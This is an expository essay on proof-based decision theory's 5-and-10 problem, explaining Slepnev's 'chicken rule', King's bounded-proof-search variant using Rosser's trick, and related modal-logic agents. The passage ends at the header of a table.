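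The theorem applies to agents that can't rule out any computable environment in advance, and most people would say they know more than that. A commenter on Garrabrant's talk observed that it's logically possible for the universe to be set up to reward you personally for diving into a sewer. Nobody tries it, because we assume the world runs on fairly simple rules and extrapolate from them. An agent that can't assume this has to accept some failures in order to learn. But the agent in the original 5-and-10 problem has the environment's source code and can prove what each option pays without trying any of them, so it doesn't need the data. It only needs to keep taking the $10 from becoming impossible, and it may be able to do that without ever choosing an option at random.

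## Taking any option the agent proves it will not take

Under the chicken rule, a deterministic agent that proves it will not take an option immediately takes that option. If it proved that it would leave the $10, it would take the $10, making the proof's conclusion false. A sound proof system cannot prove false statements, so this proof cannot exist. The agent can therefore reason about taking the $10 without being able to prove arbitrary claims about it.

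*A model of UDT with a halting oracle*, which Slepnev posted in December 2011, gives the original form of the rule. He credits the basic idea to Vladimir Nesov and himself, and calls the rule "playing chicken with the universe", after the game in which two drivers drive straight at each other and the first to swerve loses.

### Three steps and two boxes

The agent has a provability oracle for some formal system S. Suppose for now that S is PA. The agent then goes through three steps:

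1. For each option a in turn, it asks the oracle whether PA proves A ≠ a. If so, it takes a immediately.
2. For each option a, it finds a payoff u for which PA proves "if A = a, then U = u". If some option has no such payoff, it gives up. (In Slepnev's version, it has to "break down and cry because the universe is unfair".)
3. It takes the option with the highest payoff found in step 2.

One commenter doubted that an oracle can answer questions about a program that itself consults the oracle. Slepnev replied that the agent uses the oracle only to check whether a search for a proof of some statement would ever succeed. The search is an ordinary program that makes no calls to the oracle, even when the statement is about a program that does. Nobody can build such an oracle, but Soares and Fallenstein accept this in their own proof-based design because their aim is to define the best action,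 not to offer a practical algorithm.

Slepnev tests the agent on Newcomb's problem. A predictor puts $1,000 in one box. It puts $1,000,000 in a second box if it predicts that the agent will take only that box, and otherwise leaves the second box empty. Option 1 is to take only the second box, and option 2 is to take both. The environment is a short program:

- Box 1 = 1,000.
- Box 2 = 1,000,000 if A = 1, and 0 otherwise.
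- U = box 2 if A = 1, and box 1 + box 2 otherwise.

The program runs the agent twice, once for the prediction and once for the actual choice, so the prediction is always right.

**Lemma 1: PA proves "if A = 1, then U = 1,000,000" and "if A = 2, then U = 1,000".** If A = 1, the second box holds 1,000,000 and the agent gets only that box. If A = 2, the second box is empty and the agent gets 1,000 + 0. The only fact about the agent that these proofs use is that both of its runs give the same output.

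**Lemma 2. If PA is sound, it proves no other payoff for either option.** Suppose PA proved "if A = 1, then U = 42". By Lemma 1 it also proves "if A = 1, then U = 1,000,000". U has only one value, so PA would prove A ≠ 1. The oracle would report this in step 1, and the agent would take an option that PA had proved it would not take (option 1, or option 2 if PA had refuted that too and the agent checked it first), so PA would have proved a falsehood. The same argument works for any other wrong payoff and for option 2.

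So the clause doesn't take effect. In step 2 the agent finds 1,000,000 for option 1 and 1,000 for option 2, and it takes only the second box. Slepnev notes that the proof also works for many other toy problems, including the Prisoner's Dilemma against an identical program.

In the 5-and-10 problem, the eighth line of the spurious proof was that if PA proves that the agent takes the $5, then the agent takes the $5. This line fails once the clause is added. A proof that the agent takes the $5 now leads to a proof that it leaves the $10, so an agent that checks the $10 first would take the $10. The spurious proof therefore can't use Löb's theorem, which requires "the agent takes the $5" to follow from its own provability.

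The agent has to be ready to take a refuted option, because only taking it would make the refutation false. A reader of Slepnev's post proposed dropping the option from the list instead. A reply called this "a kind of fatalist decision-making", because if S proves that the agent takes some option, the agent takes it whatever it pays. The Löbian argument also defeats this rule. Suppose the agent falls back on the $5 if it finds every option refuted. Then if PA proves that the agent takes the $5, the agent drops the $10 and takes the $5, so by Löb's theorem PA does prove that the agent takes the $5.

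### Soundness and consistency

The post originally said that S would be inconsistent if the clause fired. After readers objected, Slepnev changed "inconsistent" to "unsound" and thanked one of them, Misha. An inconsistent system proves some statement and its negation, while an unsound system proves something false but may still be consistent. For example, if PA is consistent, adding the axiom "PA is inconsistent" to it gives a system that is unsound but consistent.

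If the clause fires on an option, S has proved that the agent doesn't take that option, but the agent takes it, so S is unsound. S is inconsistent only if it also proves that the agent takes the option, which depends on the order in which the agent checks its options.

If S is consistent, it cannot prove A ≠ a for the first option a that the agent checks. If S did prove A ≠ a, it would also prove that it proves this. S can prove from the agent's code that the agent takes a if S proves A ≠ a, so S would also prove A = a and be inconsistent.

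For the second option, b, S would also have to prove that the clause didn't fire on the first. This means proving that S does not prove some statement. An inconsistent system proves everything, so S would be proving its own consistency, which Gödel's second incompleteness theorem rules out for any consistent system of this kind.

A derivation in the comments shows that the clause can take effect in a consistent system. Suppose S is consistent but proves that it is inconsistent, as PA with the extra axiom does. The agent checks option a and then option b.

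1. S proves that S proves everything, including A ≠ a.
2. S therefore proves that the clause fires on a, so it proves A = a.
3. It follows that S proves A ≠ b.
4. S is in fact consistent, so it does not prove A ≠ a as well.
5. The oracle answers "no" about a and "yes" about b, and the agent takes b.

In Newcomb's problem, an agent that used this system and checked option 1 first would take both boxes and get $1,000 without reaching the step where it compares payoffs.

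### An option that is false but not refutable

The agent takes only the second box, so "the agent takes both boxes" is false, but PA cannot refute it. To prove A = 1, PA would have to prove that the clause does not fire, which implies that there is some statement PA does not prove. That would again amount to PA proving its own consistency. For the same reason, PA cannot prove Lemma 2, as Slepnev confirmed when a reader asked.

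A commenter doubted the whole argument because of this. Any system that proves A = 1 also proves A ≠ 2, so if the agent used that system, the clause would fire and the system would be unsound. The commenter asked how anyone could then claim to have proved that the agent takes only the second box. Others replied that the system used to analyse the agent need not be the one that the agent uses. ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory, can prove that PA is sound, and therefore that an agent using PA takes only the second box. An agent using ZFC itself would still choose well, but an observer would have to assume that ZFC is sound. Whatever system the agent uses, predicting its choice requires an assumption that the system cannot prove.

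PA cannot refute A = 2, so adding A = 2 to PA as an axiom does not create a contradiction. One commenter first thought this might solve an old problem about counterfactuals, since it gives a consistent theory of what would happen under each option, but then doubted it. One could get the same result by replacing the agent with an equivalent program that S cannot analyze, but that requires first finding every copy of the agent in the world, which is the hard part of the problem. Fallenstein later raised a different worry, that in these theories the agent takes the untaken option only because the clause has been triggered.

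### Where the rule came from

According to Nesov's account in the comments, members of a decision theory mailing list had been looking for conditions under which an agent without an oracle would find the intended conditionals. In April 2011 he arrived at an explicit rule: "To avoid confusion, immediately perform any action that implies absurdity". That December, Slepnev posted a thought experiment with an oracle, and Nesov pointed out that the rule gave a much nicer result there.

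The rule replaced an earlier design that limited proof length. In Slepnev's *What a reduction of “could” could look like* (2010), the agent looks for proofs of "if A = a, then U = u" up to some maximum length, then takes the option with the largest u it has found. It solves the same Newcomb problem without a special rule for refuted options. If PA could easily prove that the agent won't take an option, it could also easily prove that the option pays a trillion dollars. The agent would then take the option to get the trillion, and PA would have proved a falsehood. So this agent already takes refuted options, as the chicken rule later required, because it picks the largest payoff it has proved.

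The argument only works if the limit is long enough for the agent to find the relevant proofs. Slepnev's 2011 post calls the limit "a magic constant", because nothing in the environment's program determines what it should be. But an agent that searches without a limit has to stop at some point, and it may stop at a silly conditional before it finds the serious one. With an oracle there is no need to choose a limit, and the clause ensures that each option has at most one provable payoff. (*A model of UDT without proof limits* (Slepnev, 2012) adapts the rule to agents that have no oracle.)

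Nesov (2012), in *Predictability of Decisions and the Diagonal Method*, compares the chicken rule to the standard proof that no program can tell, for every program, whether it will halt. If such a predictor existed, one could write a program that runs the predictor on its own code and then does the opposite of what it predicts. The chicken rule applies the same method to the agent's own proof system, since the agent takes any action the system proves it will not take.

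### An agent that cannot see its own choice

Benson-Tilsen does not find the rule fully satisfactory, because the agent seems to be "deliberately sabotaging its own self-knowledge". The agent is built so that it can't prove what it will do, even though an observer with slightly stronger axioms can.

The clause rules out a fairly narrow set of proofs, however. Nesov points out that it only has to keep statements like "I cooperate" unprovable. The agent may still be able to prove "If I cooperate, my copy cooperates", which is the kind of statement it needs in a Prisoner's Dilemma. In the comments he suggests that having *control* over an event might mean being unable to predict it outright but able to predict it given an assumption about one's own decision. This seems a good answer for an agent that is choosing now, since it needs to compare its options and doesn't need to know the result beforehand.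 It's less reassuring for an agent that wants to plan today around what it will do tomorrow.

A reader of Slepnev's post wanted an agent that could sometimes prove its decision in advance, and proposed replacing calls to the agent in the environment's program with a fixed action and comparing the results. Someone pointed out that against an identical opponent, this would amount to playing against a program that always cooperates or always defects, so the agent would defect. The reader revised the proposal so that the agent would first prove which other programs in the environment are equivalent to it, and replace those too. This might work, but the agent would have to find its copies one by one, which the proof-based design avoids.

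A later critic on LessWrong argued that an agent can get around the clause by proving things about events that accompany its choice. Suppose the agent always pictures only the number it is about to choose. If it can prove that it will picture a 5, then taking the $10 implies a contradiction, and it can prove any payoff for the $10 without first proving what it will choose. This objection seems to fail if the agent has an oracle. The same contradiction proves that the agent does not take the $10, and the oracle reports everything provable, so the clause would apply before the agent compared payoffs. It is harder to answer the critic's more general complaint that the clause blocks one kind of contradiction without providing a way to construct counterfactuals.

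### Would the agent keep the clause?

Benson-Tilsen also thinks it unclear whether an agent that could edit its own source code would keep the clause. Removing it changes what PA can prove about the agent, and that can change what the agent does. But if PA is sound, the clause never runs, so it may look like dead code that is safe to remove.

The agent can't use its own method to decide whether to keep the clause. Suppose it will face the 5-and-10 problem tomorrow and can delete the clause today. PA cannot prove that the version with the clause takes the $10, because such a proof would trigger the clause and make that version take the $5. If the version without the clause uses the bad search order from the nine-line argument, PA can prove that it takes the $5. The agent can therefore assign a value to the worse version but not to the better one, so it gives up in step 2. An agent with stronger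 axioms could see that it should keep the clause, but it would have the same problem when judging a version of itself that used those stronger axioms.

### Probabilities and false beliefs

For an agent that uses probabilities, the natural equivalent is to immediately take any action to which it assigns probability 0. Benson-Tilsen considers this rule in a framework by Paul Christiano and colleagues, in which a probability distribution can assign probabilities to statements about itself. He warns that the rule may only give such actions *infinitesimal* probability, which is above zero but smaller than any ordinary positive number.

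That may be too little to be useful. An infinitesimal probability is smaller than the ordinary probability of even a very rare accident, so the expected payoff would mostly describe what happens after an accident, as it does with a very small ε. Benson-Tilsen takes this difficulty as a reason to look for a theory of uncertainty about logic itself, in which an agent doesn't automatically believe everything that follows from its beliefs.

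The rule also makes some false beliefs much more dangerous. PA is almost certainly sound, but an agent that acts in the world needs further axioms about its surroundings, and some of those may be wrong. If a designer adds the axiom "this agent never takes the option that loses $1,000,000", it could be true and harmless for an agent without the rule, but an agent with the rule immediately proves that it will not take the option, and therefore takes it. An agent could also make the same mistake on its own by generalizing too confidently from its record ("I have never done this, so I never will").

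If S is inconsistent, it proves for every option that the agent will not take it, so the agent takes whichever option it checks first. When asked about such a case, Slepnev replied that it can only happen if S is unsound. That is a good answer if the goal is to define the best action, but an engineer would want to know how badly the agent behaves when one of its axioms is wrong.

### Two agents that check their options in a different order

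Step 2 can fail even if S is sound, because PA may not prove any payoff for some option. Slepnev hoped that the problems where PA proves a payoff for every option would be roughly the "fair" ones, where only the agent's action determines the payoff. (A universe that rewards agents for having a particular source code is unfair.) He admitted he had no strong argument for this. A reader suggested giving a payoff of 0 to any option without a provable payoff. Slepnev agreed this variant would work, but was uncomfortable calling the resulting agent optimal.

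In 2013, a contributor to LessWrong described a failure caused only by the order of the checks in step 1. Two agents with the chicken rule, here called Alice and Bob, play a Prisoner's Dilemma in which a lone defector gets 5 and a lone cooperator gets 0. Alice first checks whether PA proves that she does not defect, and Bob first checks whether PA proves that he does not cooperate. Each cooperates with an exact copy of itself, but when they play each other, Alice gives up.

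The argument relies on PA being unable to prove its own consistency. Anything PA proves must therefore also hold in the hypothetical case where PA is inconsistent. In that case PA proves everything, so the clause makes each agent take the first option it checks. Alice defects and gets 5, while Bob cooperates and gets 0. So 5 is the only payoff PA could prove for Alice's defecting, and 0 is the only one it could prove for Bob's cooperating.

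Bob will not cooperate for a payoff of 0, because defecting always gives him more. Suppose PA proved that Alice gets 5 if she defects. No outcome is better for her, so she would defect if she got as far as comparing payoffs. But Bob doesn't cooperate, so she wouldn't get 5, and PA would have proved a falsehood. PA therefore does not prove any payoff for her defecting, and she gives up in step 2.

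Slepnev replied that he had claimed a result only for identical agents. He asked whether an agent *should* cooperate with a slightly modified version of itself when it can't prove that the other version won't exploit it. He thought that games between different agents probably needed a big new idea.

Another participant suggested dropping the chicken rule. With a stronger oracle, the agent would look through all theorems of the form "if A = a, then U is at least u", take the option with the highest u, and return an error if there is no highest. The objector replied that if PA proves that this agent returns an error, it also proves that the agent takes no option, and so it proves every statement of this form. There is then no highest u, and the agent does return an error. By Löb's theorem, PA therefore proves that the agent returns an error.

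The participant then proposed that the agent search all of PA's theorems and take the first option it finds refuted, instead of checking the options one at a time. The objector replied that two agents might search the theorems in different orders, which would cause the same trouble unless PA could prove that the two orders led to matching actions. More generally, the objector thought that such an agent would always depend on what it does in the hypothetical case where PA is inconsistent. The objection doesn't affect Newcomb's problem, where the payoff of each option follows from the environment's code whatever the agent does. But it shows that the chicken rule only prevents PA from proving a wrong payoff for an option, and doesn't ensure that PA can prove the right one.

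### How often each safeguard fires

Garrabrant describes the chicken rule as the proof-based counterpart of exploration. The similarity is clearest in his deterministic rule for an agent with a logical inductor. The agent takes an option whenever the market's probability that it will do so falls below ε, which is much like following a chicken rule with the threshold raised from zero to ε.

Raising the threshold means the agent has to act against its own judgement far less often. With two options and ε = 0.01, an agent that explores picks at random about 10,000 times in a million decisions, and about half of those picks go against its estimates. If PA is sound, an agent with the chicken rule never takes a forced action. It avoids spurious counterfactuals without the occasional failures that, according to a commenter on *What Would I Do*, an agent using a logical inductor must accept to avoid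 them.

When the agent's axioms are wrong, the chicken rule can lose more than random exploration. Suppose one of the agent's two options loses $1,000,000, and a false axiom lets it prove that it won't take that option. An agent that explores with ε = 0.01 takes the bad option in half of its random picks, or with probability 0.005, so it loses an expected $5,000 per decision with or without the axiom. If the chicken rule makes the agent take that option, it loses $1,000,000 every time it faces the decision until someone corrects the axiom.

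The chicken rule also gives the agent no data, because it never triggers. An agent that doesn't know the environment's code may be unable to prove what taking the $10 pays, and the rule won't help it find out. The rule suits an agent that already has the code and only needs protection from proofs about itself, though the 2011 version also requires an oracle that nobody can build.

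## A computable design in which the bad option stays impossible

The 2011 version of the chicken rule needs an oracle because the agent has to know whether any of infinitely many proofs refutes an option. An ordinary program can run a similar check if it searches only proofs up to some length. Christopher King described such a program in a February 2023 LessWrong post, *Threatening to do the impossible*. The site's wiki lists the post under *Functional Decision Theory*, a theory in which an agent treats its decision as the output of a fixed mathematical function and asks which output would bring the best outcome.

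King knew that random exploration was the usual fix and found his own much more satisfying. Exploration makes the bad option possible. King's agent is deterministic, and PA can prove that it does not take the bad option. The agent can still work out how much utility that option would give, because it finishes its search before it reaches any such proof.

### A race between two proofs

King writes f for the agent's program and u for the program that computes the payoff. The agent has a finite list of options and considers them one at a time. For each option s, it goes through the proofs of PA from the shortest upwards, looking for two kinds of conclusion:

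- If a proof ends in "f ≠ s", the agent returns s at once.
- If a proof ends in "if f = s, then u = r" for some number r, the agent stores r as the payoff of s and moves on to the next option.

Once every option has a payoff, the agent returns the option with the highest payoff. A proof's length is its number of characters, so there are finitely many proofs of each length.

King's one assumption about u is that, for every option s, PA proves "if f = s, then u = r" for some rational number r. In other words, anyone who knows what f returns can work out the payoff. This assumption ensures that every search ends, and it holds in both the 5-and-10 problem and Newcomb's problem. But there may be no such proof if the payoff also depends on another agent that is running its own search. If there is none, an agent with an oracle would discover this and give up, whereas King's agent would search forever.

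The program u takes no input. It contains f's definition, or an equivalent one, so f affects the payoff only through the mathematical fact of what f returns. The agent therefore doesn't have to find its copies, as in Slepnev's designs. King warns that, beyond the copies, the supposition affects every theorem that mentions f or something mathematically related to it, including theorems that have nothing to do with the decision. He compares it to a search-and-replace on mathematics, and says a detailed analysis would depend heavily on how the formal system is set up.

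He also denies that the agent is considering a counterfactual in the traditional sense. The agent asks what follows if the actual world is one where it chooses s, as in a material conditional, rather than imagining a different world where it does.

Suppose that in the 5-and-10 problem, the shortest payoff proof for each bill gives its true payoff and is 40 characters long. Real proofs would be much longer. The agent searches all proofs of up to 40 characters for the $5 and stores 5. It does the same for the $10, stores 10, and takes the $10.

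### Rosser's trick

King labels the line that returns s "Rosser's trick", after the logician J. Barkley Rosser. The trick comes from Rosser's 1936 refinement of Gödel's first incompleteness theorem. In 1931, Gödel had constructed a sentence equivalent to its own unprovability. If PA is consistent, it can't prove this sentence, but Gödel needed a stronger assumption to show that PA can't disprove it either. Rosser removed the extra assumption by using a different sentence.

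Put all of PA's proofs in a fixed list, with shorter ones first. Rosser's sentence R is equivalent to "any proof of R comes later in the list than some proof of not-R". If PA is consistent, it can neither prove nor disprove R:

- **Suppose PA proves R, and the proof is number k in the list.** Since PA is consistent, none of the first k proofs is a proof of not-R. PA can check those k proofs one by one, so it proves that R has a proof with no proof of not-R before it. This amounts to not-R, so PA is inconsistent after all.
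- **Suppose PA proves not-R, and the proof is number k.** Then none of the first k proofs is a proof of R, and PA can check this too. Any proof of R would have to come after number k, and therefore after a proof of not-R. This amounts to R, so PA is again inconsistent.

Both arguments depend on which of two proofs comes first, and PA can settle this by checking finitely many cases. King's agent similarly depends on whether a proof of a payoff for s comes before a refutation of s.

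### What the clause guarantees

Let n be the length of the shortest proof of any statement "if f = s, then u = r". If PA is consistent, it has no proof of "f ≠ s" with n characters or fewer.

To see why, suppose that one or more options did have such a short refutation, and let s be the first of them in the agent's order. For every earlier option, the agent finds a payoff and moves on, so it gets to s. There it finds the refutation before it accepts a payoff, and it returns s. This run has finitely many steps and PA can prove each of them, so PA proves f = s. But PA also proves f ≠ s, so it is inconsistent. (To cover refutations of exactly n characters, the agent has to check every proof of a given length for refutations before it accepts a payoff of that length.)

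This argument only needs PA to be consistent, whereas the oracle version needs it to be sound. With the oracle, consistency protects only the first option the agent checks, because PA cannot prove that the agent moves past it. King's agent moves past the first option after checking finitely many proofs, and PA can prove that none of them is a refutation.

The difference matters for a system that is consistent but proves its own inconsistency. In Newcomb's problem, an agent with an oracle that used such a system took both boxes and got $1,000. The system proves that a refutation of each option exists but gives no bound on its length. King's agent acts only on refutations it finds in its own search, so the clause never applies. If King's agent also finds the right payoffs, it takes only the second box and gets $1,000,000.

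PA refutes every option that King's agent doesn't take, because it can trace the run of any program that halts. By the guarantee, its refutation of the $5 must be longer than n characters, where n is the length at which the agent stopped searching on the $5, so the search can't find it. With an oracle, PA could not refute the untaken option at all.

If PA is consistent, the line that returns s never runs. PA can't use this fact to give a short proof of the agent's choice, because it would have to prove its own consistency, which Gödel's second theorem rules out. PA can still prove that the line doesn't run in this particular case by tracing the agent's steps, but that proof is longer.

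King compares his reasoning to Gödel's speed-up theorem, according to which some statements have short proofs in a stronger system but only very long ones in a weaker system. A standard example is a sentence equivalent to "PA has no proof of this sentence with fewer than a million characters". If PA had such a proof, PA could also prove that this proof exists, which would refute the sentence. So if PA is consistent, the sentence is true. PA can prove it by checking every text with fewer than a million characters, but that proof is itself at least a million characters long. Adding the axiom that PA is consistent makes it possible to prove the sentence in a few lines, and to show just as quickly that the clause in King's agent never fires.

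### Wrong axioms, and a version for people

King's agent is still vulnerable to a false axiom such as "this agent never takes the option that loses $1,000,000". The axiom lets the agent prove in one line that it won't take the option. This proof is likely to be shorter than any proof of what the option pays, so the agent finds it first and takes the option. Tracing the run proves that the agent took the option, so the axioms are inconsistent.

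The limited search gives some protection against subtly inconsistent axioms. If deriving a contradiction takes a very long proof, the agent may decide before finding it. An oracle would immediately return every consequence of the contradiction.

King also offers a version for people, in a section that he marks as humour. A person considers each option in turn and works out what would happen if they took it. If they conclude unconditionally that they won't take an option, they have to take it. King's example is a walker in a park wondering whether to jump into the lake. The walker can't dismiss the swim by saying "I would never do that", because they would then have to do it, so they have to think about what the swim would be like. They may still conclude "if I swim, I won't do any of the other things", because that conclusion is conditional and doesn't trigger the rule.

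He recommends deciding on a list of acceptable options before starting. Otherwise, someone who concluded that they would never scream as loudly as possible in public would then have to do it. The same precaution would help a machine, since the clause can only force it to take an option on its list. But a designer who could reliably leave out every disastrous option would already know a good deal about what the options do.

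### A false payoff that doesn't depend on a refutation

King claims that the agent cannot be misled by the principle of explosion. A payoff proof that first proves "f ≠ s" and then derives an arbitrary payoff is longer than the refutation it contains. That refutation is longer than n, so the agent stops before reaching such a proof. King does not claim to have solved the problem completely, because he considers "spurious counterfactual" too vague a term for that. He acknowledges that a spurious payoff could still get through if a shorter proof reached it in some other way.

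King doesn't work out how large this gap is, but it can be done. The gap doesn't apply to the option the agent takes. Suppose the agent takes s because it stored a payoff of r. PA proves "if f = s, then u = r", and by tracing the run it also proves f = s, so it proves u = r. If the true payoff were different, PA could prove that too by tracing u, which would make PA inconsistent. The agent therefore always gets the payoff it expected. It can still undervalue a good option and reject it, which is the original 5-and-10 mistake.

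Suppose PA has a proof of n characters that the $10 pays 0, and that this proof doesn't use "the agent leaves the $10" as a step. The proof of the true payoff, 10, has h characters, where h > n, so the agent finds the false payoff first. Together the two proofs imply that the agent leaves the $10, since u can't be both 0 and 10. In his work on bounded proofs, Critch also measures length in characters, and has a rule that joining proofs of lengths a and b gives a proof of length at most a + b + c, where c is a constant. By this rule, the $10 has a refutation of about n + h + c characters.

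The guarantee only rules out refutations of up to n characters. A refutation of n + h + c characters is longer, so the false payoff is compatible with everything King proved. The agent would store a payoff of 0 for the $10 and take the $5, and PA would still be consistent.

King mentions a way to strengthen the guarantee. After finding a payoff at length n, the agent can keep looking for a refutation for a while longer, up to "n + 100 or something". Call the extra length the margin, m. By the same argument as before, PA then has no refutation of up to n + m characters. This rules out the false payoff if the joined refutation falls within that range:

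n + h + c ≤ n + m, or m ≥ h + c

The length of the false proof cancels out, so only the length of the honest proof matters. With c = 5, which is unrealistically small but keeps the arithmetic simple, an honest proof of 40 characters requires a margin of 45, so a margin of 100 is enough. If the honest proof has 1,000 characters, the agent needs a margin of 1,005, and a margin of 100 leaves the false payoff possible.

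Honest proofs can easily be this long, as in Slepnev's 2012 example, where the branch that yields 10 contains a long computation. Even in the simplest problems, an honest proof has to refer to the environment's program, so 100 characters is not much.

The designer usually doesn't know h. When the agent finds its first payoff proof, it learns n, but it can't tell whether that proof is the honest one. Doubling the search, with a margin of n + c, isn't enough. A false payoff is a danger only when its proof is shorter than the honest one, and in that case n + c is less than the required margin of h + c.

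A margin of 10ⁿ would do better. If the false proof had 30 characters, this margin would cover honest proofs of almost 10³⁰ characters. But no such formula works for every environment, because no computable function of a statement's length limits the length of its shortest proof. If there were one, a program could decide whether PA proves any given statement by checking all proofs up to the limit, and no program can do this.

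An oracle avoids this difficulty because its search has no limit, so it reports the joined refutation however long the honest proof is. Slepnev could therefore show that each option in Newcomb's problem has only one provable payoff without addressing proof length. King's design removes the oracle but loses some of this protection.

### What the search costs

The design is computable, but nobody could run it on a realistic problem. If PA's formulas are written with 20 symbols, there are 20⁴⁰ strings of 40 characters, or about 10⁵². A computer checking a billion billion strings per second would take roughly 25 million billion times the age of the universe to check them all. Each extra character multiplies the work by 20, so a margin of 100 characters multiplies it by about 10¹³⁰. King acknowledges that ruling out more spurious proofs makes the algorithm less efficient.

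A clever theorem prover could find an honest payoff proof much faster than this, but it would not be enough to run the clause, because the agent has to be sure it hasn't missed a short refutation. If it missed one, it would not return s, and the argument that such refutations don't exist would fail. So the guarantee depends on an exhaustive search, or on a method equally reliable at finding short refutations.

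### Löb's theorem for short proofs

After King published the post, Nesov told him the idea already existed as the chicken rule. King added a note at the top saying so, but kept the post up because he liked his own presentation. Doing without an oracle wasn't new either. The wiki entry *ambient decision theory*, on a variant of UDT that relies on first-order logic, lists Slepnev's *A model of UDT without proof limits* among earlier posts. King said he thought the original argument was elegant, but found it a bit like cheating to give a program an oracle for questions its formal system can't decide.

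Nesov also said that an agent formulated in provability logic doesn't need the chicken rule, and that the result holds without an oracle if one uses a variant of Löb's theorem for proofs of bounded length. King was interested in the second point because he hadn't known how long an agent would have to search if it couldn't search forever.

Critch proved a theorem of this kind in 2016. It concerns a family of statements, P(1), P(2), P(3) and so on, and a length limit L(k) that grows with k. Suppose PA proves that, for every large enough k, if P(k) has a proof of at most L(k) characters, then P(k) is true. Then, if L grows fast enough, PA proves P(k) for every large enough k.

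The proof follows the usual argument for Löb's theorem but keeps track of length at every step. Joining two proofs adds a few characters, and proving that a proof exists takes more characters than the proof itself. Even with these additions, the argument fits within the limit for large k, because a proof can refer to a limit much larger than its own length. The number 1,000,000 takes only seven digits to write, so a short proof can refer to all proofs of up to a million characters.

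Critch applies the theorem to a program called FairBot, which cooperates in a Prisoner's Dilemma if it finds a proof of at most k characters that its opponent cooperates. When two FairBots play each other, each has to reason about the other's search, which is in turn about its own. For large enough k, each still finds a short proof that the other cooperates, so both cooperate. Critch's blog post *The Problem of IndignationBot, Part 4* describes a program that defects against everyone, even a program that always cooperates. He concludes that "infinite computational resources are not to blame for the weirdness" and suspects that similar effects could arise in reasoning systems that don't use formal logic.

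Löb's theorem can therefore help an agent cooperate, but it can also produce short self-fulfilling proofs of the kind that King's clause should prevent. To test the clause, let P be "if the agent takes the $10, it gets $0", and suppose the agent finds a proof of P before it finds the true payoff. Without the clause, the agent takes the $5, which makes P true, so the theorem applies as it did to the earlier spurious proofs.

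With the clause, the agent might also find a refutation of the $10 first, in which case it takes the $10 and gets $10, and P is false. Löb's theorem can be used to prove P only if PA can rule this out. PA can't prove its own consistency, which would rule it out in a line or two. PA could instead list every proof within the agent's search and check that none refutes the $10, but this list is longer than any single proof in the search, so a proof of P that contained it would be too long for the agent to find.

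So the simplest self-fulfilling argument fails against King's agent, even with no margin. This doesn't prove that every such argument fails, because there may be a shorter way to rule out the refutation in PA than listing all the proofs. If PA is consistent, a margin of at least h + c makes them all fail, because the agent then cannot store a false payoff for the $10, whatever proof is used.

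## The view that neither safeguard is needed

Nesov told King that an agent formulated in provability logic doesn't need the chicken rule. Such an agent has no clause about refuted options and never acts at random, yet it takes the $10. Its only protection is the order in which it looks for proofs. Others object to exploration, some because an agent is naturally unsure what it will do, and some because it can learn while trying bad options far less often.

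### Starting with the best outcome

Provability logic is a small formal language for reasoning about □, "PA proves". Vladimir Slepnev, writing as cousin_it (2017), in *Using modal fixed points to formalize logical causality*, uses it to describe an agent's action as a sentence A and the outcome it wants as a sentence O. The agent makes A true exactly when PA proves that A implies O:

A ↔ □(A → O)

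O can also depend on A. If O is "not A", for example, then A is equivalent to "PA is inconsistent". Since PA is consistent, A is false, and the agent gets the outcome it wants by not acting.

With several options and a finite list of possible outcomes, the agent follows this procedure:

1. Start with the best outcome and work down to the worst.
2. For each outcome, go through the options in a fixed order. Ask a provability oracle whether PA proves "if I take this option, I get this outcome", and take the first option for which it does.
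3. If no option provably leads to any outcome, take a default option.

Suppose PA proved that this agent leaves the $10. By the principle of explosion, PA would also prove that taking the $10 brings the best outcome on the list. The agent checks the best outcome first, so it would find this proof immediately and take the $10. In the comments, Slepnev notes that the explicit chicken rule is gone and that he can't remember why it was needed. Demski later remarks that the design "implicitly contains a sort of chicken rule". Fallenstein suggests that the rule was needed because the 2011 version looked for only one payoff per option, so it could stop at a false low one.

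The 5-and-10 problem has two outcomes, $10 and $5. Suppose the agent starts with the $5 bill and checks whether PA proves "if I take the $5, I get $10". If PA proved this, the agent would take the $5 and get $5, so PA would have proved a falsehood. PA therefore doesn't prove it, and the agent next checks whether PA proves "if I take the $10, I get $10". PA does prove this, so the agent takes the $10.

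Slepnev leaves the general proof as an exercise, but it is short. Assume that PA is sound and proves the true outcome of every option. The agent takes an option because PA proves that the option leads to outcome o, and by soundness the agent gets o. If another option had a better true outcome, PA would prove that too, and the agent would have found that proof earlier.

Under this proof, PA can still prove false payoffs, but only harmless ones. Fallenstein showed this with a case where the agent asks about the $10 bill first, correcting Slepnev, who had thought such payoffs were unprovable. PA proves "if I take the $10, I get $10", so the agent takes the $10 after one question. This run is short enough for PA to prove that the agent leaves the $5, and hence "if I take the $5, I get $10". This spurious counterfactual is harmless because the agent already has the best outcome. Fallenstein's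 corrected claim is that the agent either gets the best possible outcome or finds no spurious counterfactuals.

In this case PA can also prove what the agent will do, which the explicit clause never allows for an agent with a sound proof system. But this works only if the agent happens to ask about the actions in the right order. If it asks about the $5 first, PA can't prove that it takes the $10. Such a proof would show that the agent doesn't take the $5, so PA would also prove that taking the $5 brings $10, and the agent would then take the $5.

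The harmless proofs do cause trouble for an observer who uses the same conditionals to ask whether the agent could have done better. *Third-person counterfactuals* points out that an agent without an explicit clause can leave such an observer without a usable answer about an option the agent didn't take. In Fallenstein's case, an observer who asks what the $5 would have paid gets two answers, $5 and $10. With the explicit clause, PA proves one payoff for each option.

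The design also needs PA to be strong enough for the problem. Suppose option 1 gives a reward if PA is consistent, and option 2 gives one if it isn't. PA can't prove which option gives the reward, so the agent takes its default option, which may be wrong. Adding the axiom "PA is consistent" fixes this. Fallenstein proved more generally that if PA can prove that only the agent's action determines the outcome, then adding some true axiom makes the agent choose optimally. But no single choice of axioms works for every such problem, because for any given agent, one can build a problem that rewards every option except the one that agent takes.

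### The payoff the agent tries first

The 2011 agent also does not need an explicit clause if it tries the possible payoffs in the right order. The nine-line argument that led an agent to take the $5 used one bad order, and Benson-Tilsen works out what happens under every other order.

The payoff that his agent stores for an option is always either the true one or the first one it tried. If PA proves a false payoff for an option, it also proves the true one. The two contradict each other, so PA proves that the agent won't take the option. It then proves every payoff for that option, including the first one the agent tries, so the agent stores that one. The agent's choice therefore depends only on these two payoffs for each option.

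He says that one option *dominates* another if its true payoff and its first-tried payoff are both higher than the other's first-tried payoff. An option is *safe* if it dominates every option that truly pays more and no option that truly pays less dominates it. He proves that there is always exactly one safe option, and that the agent takes it. (A tie-breaking rule, which doesn't matter here, covers equal payoffs.)

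With two bills, this means that the agent takes the $5 exactly when the $5 dominates the $10:

| First payoff tried for the $5 | First payoff tried for the $10 | Does the $5 dominate the $10? | The agent takes |
|---|---|---|---|
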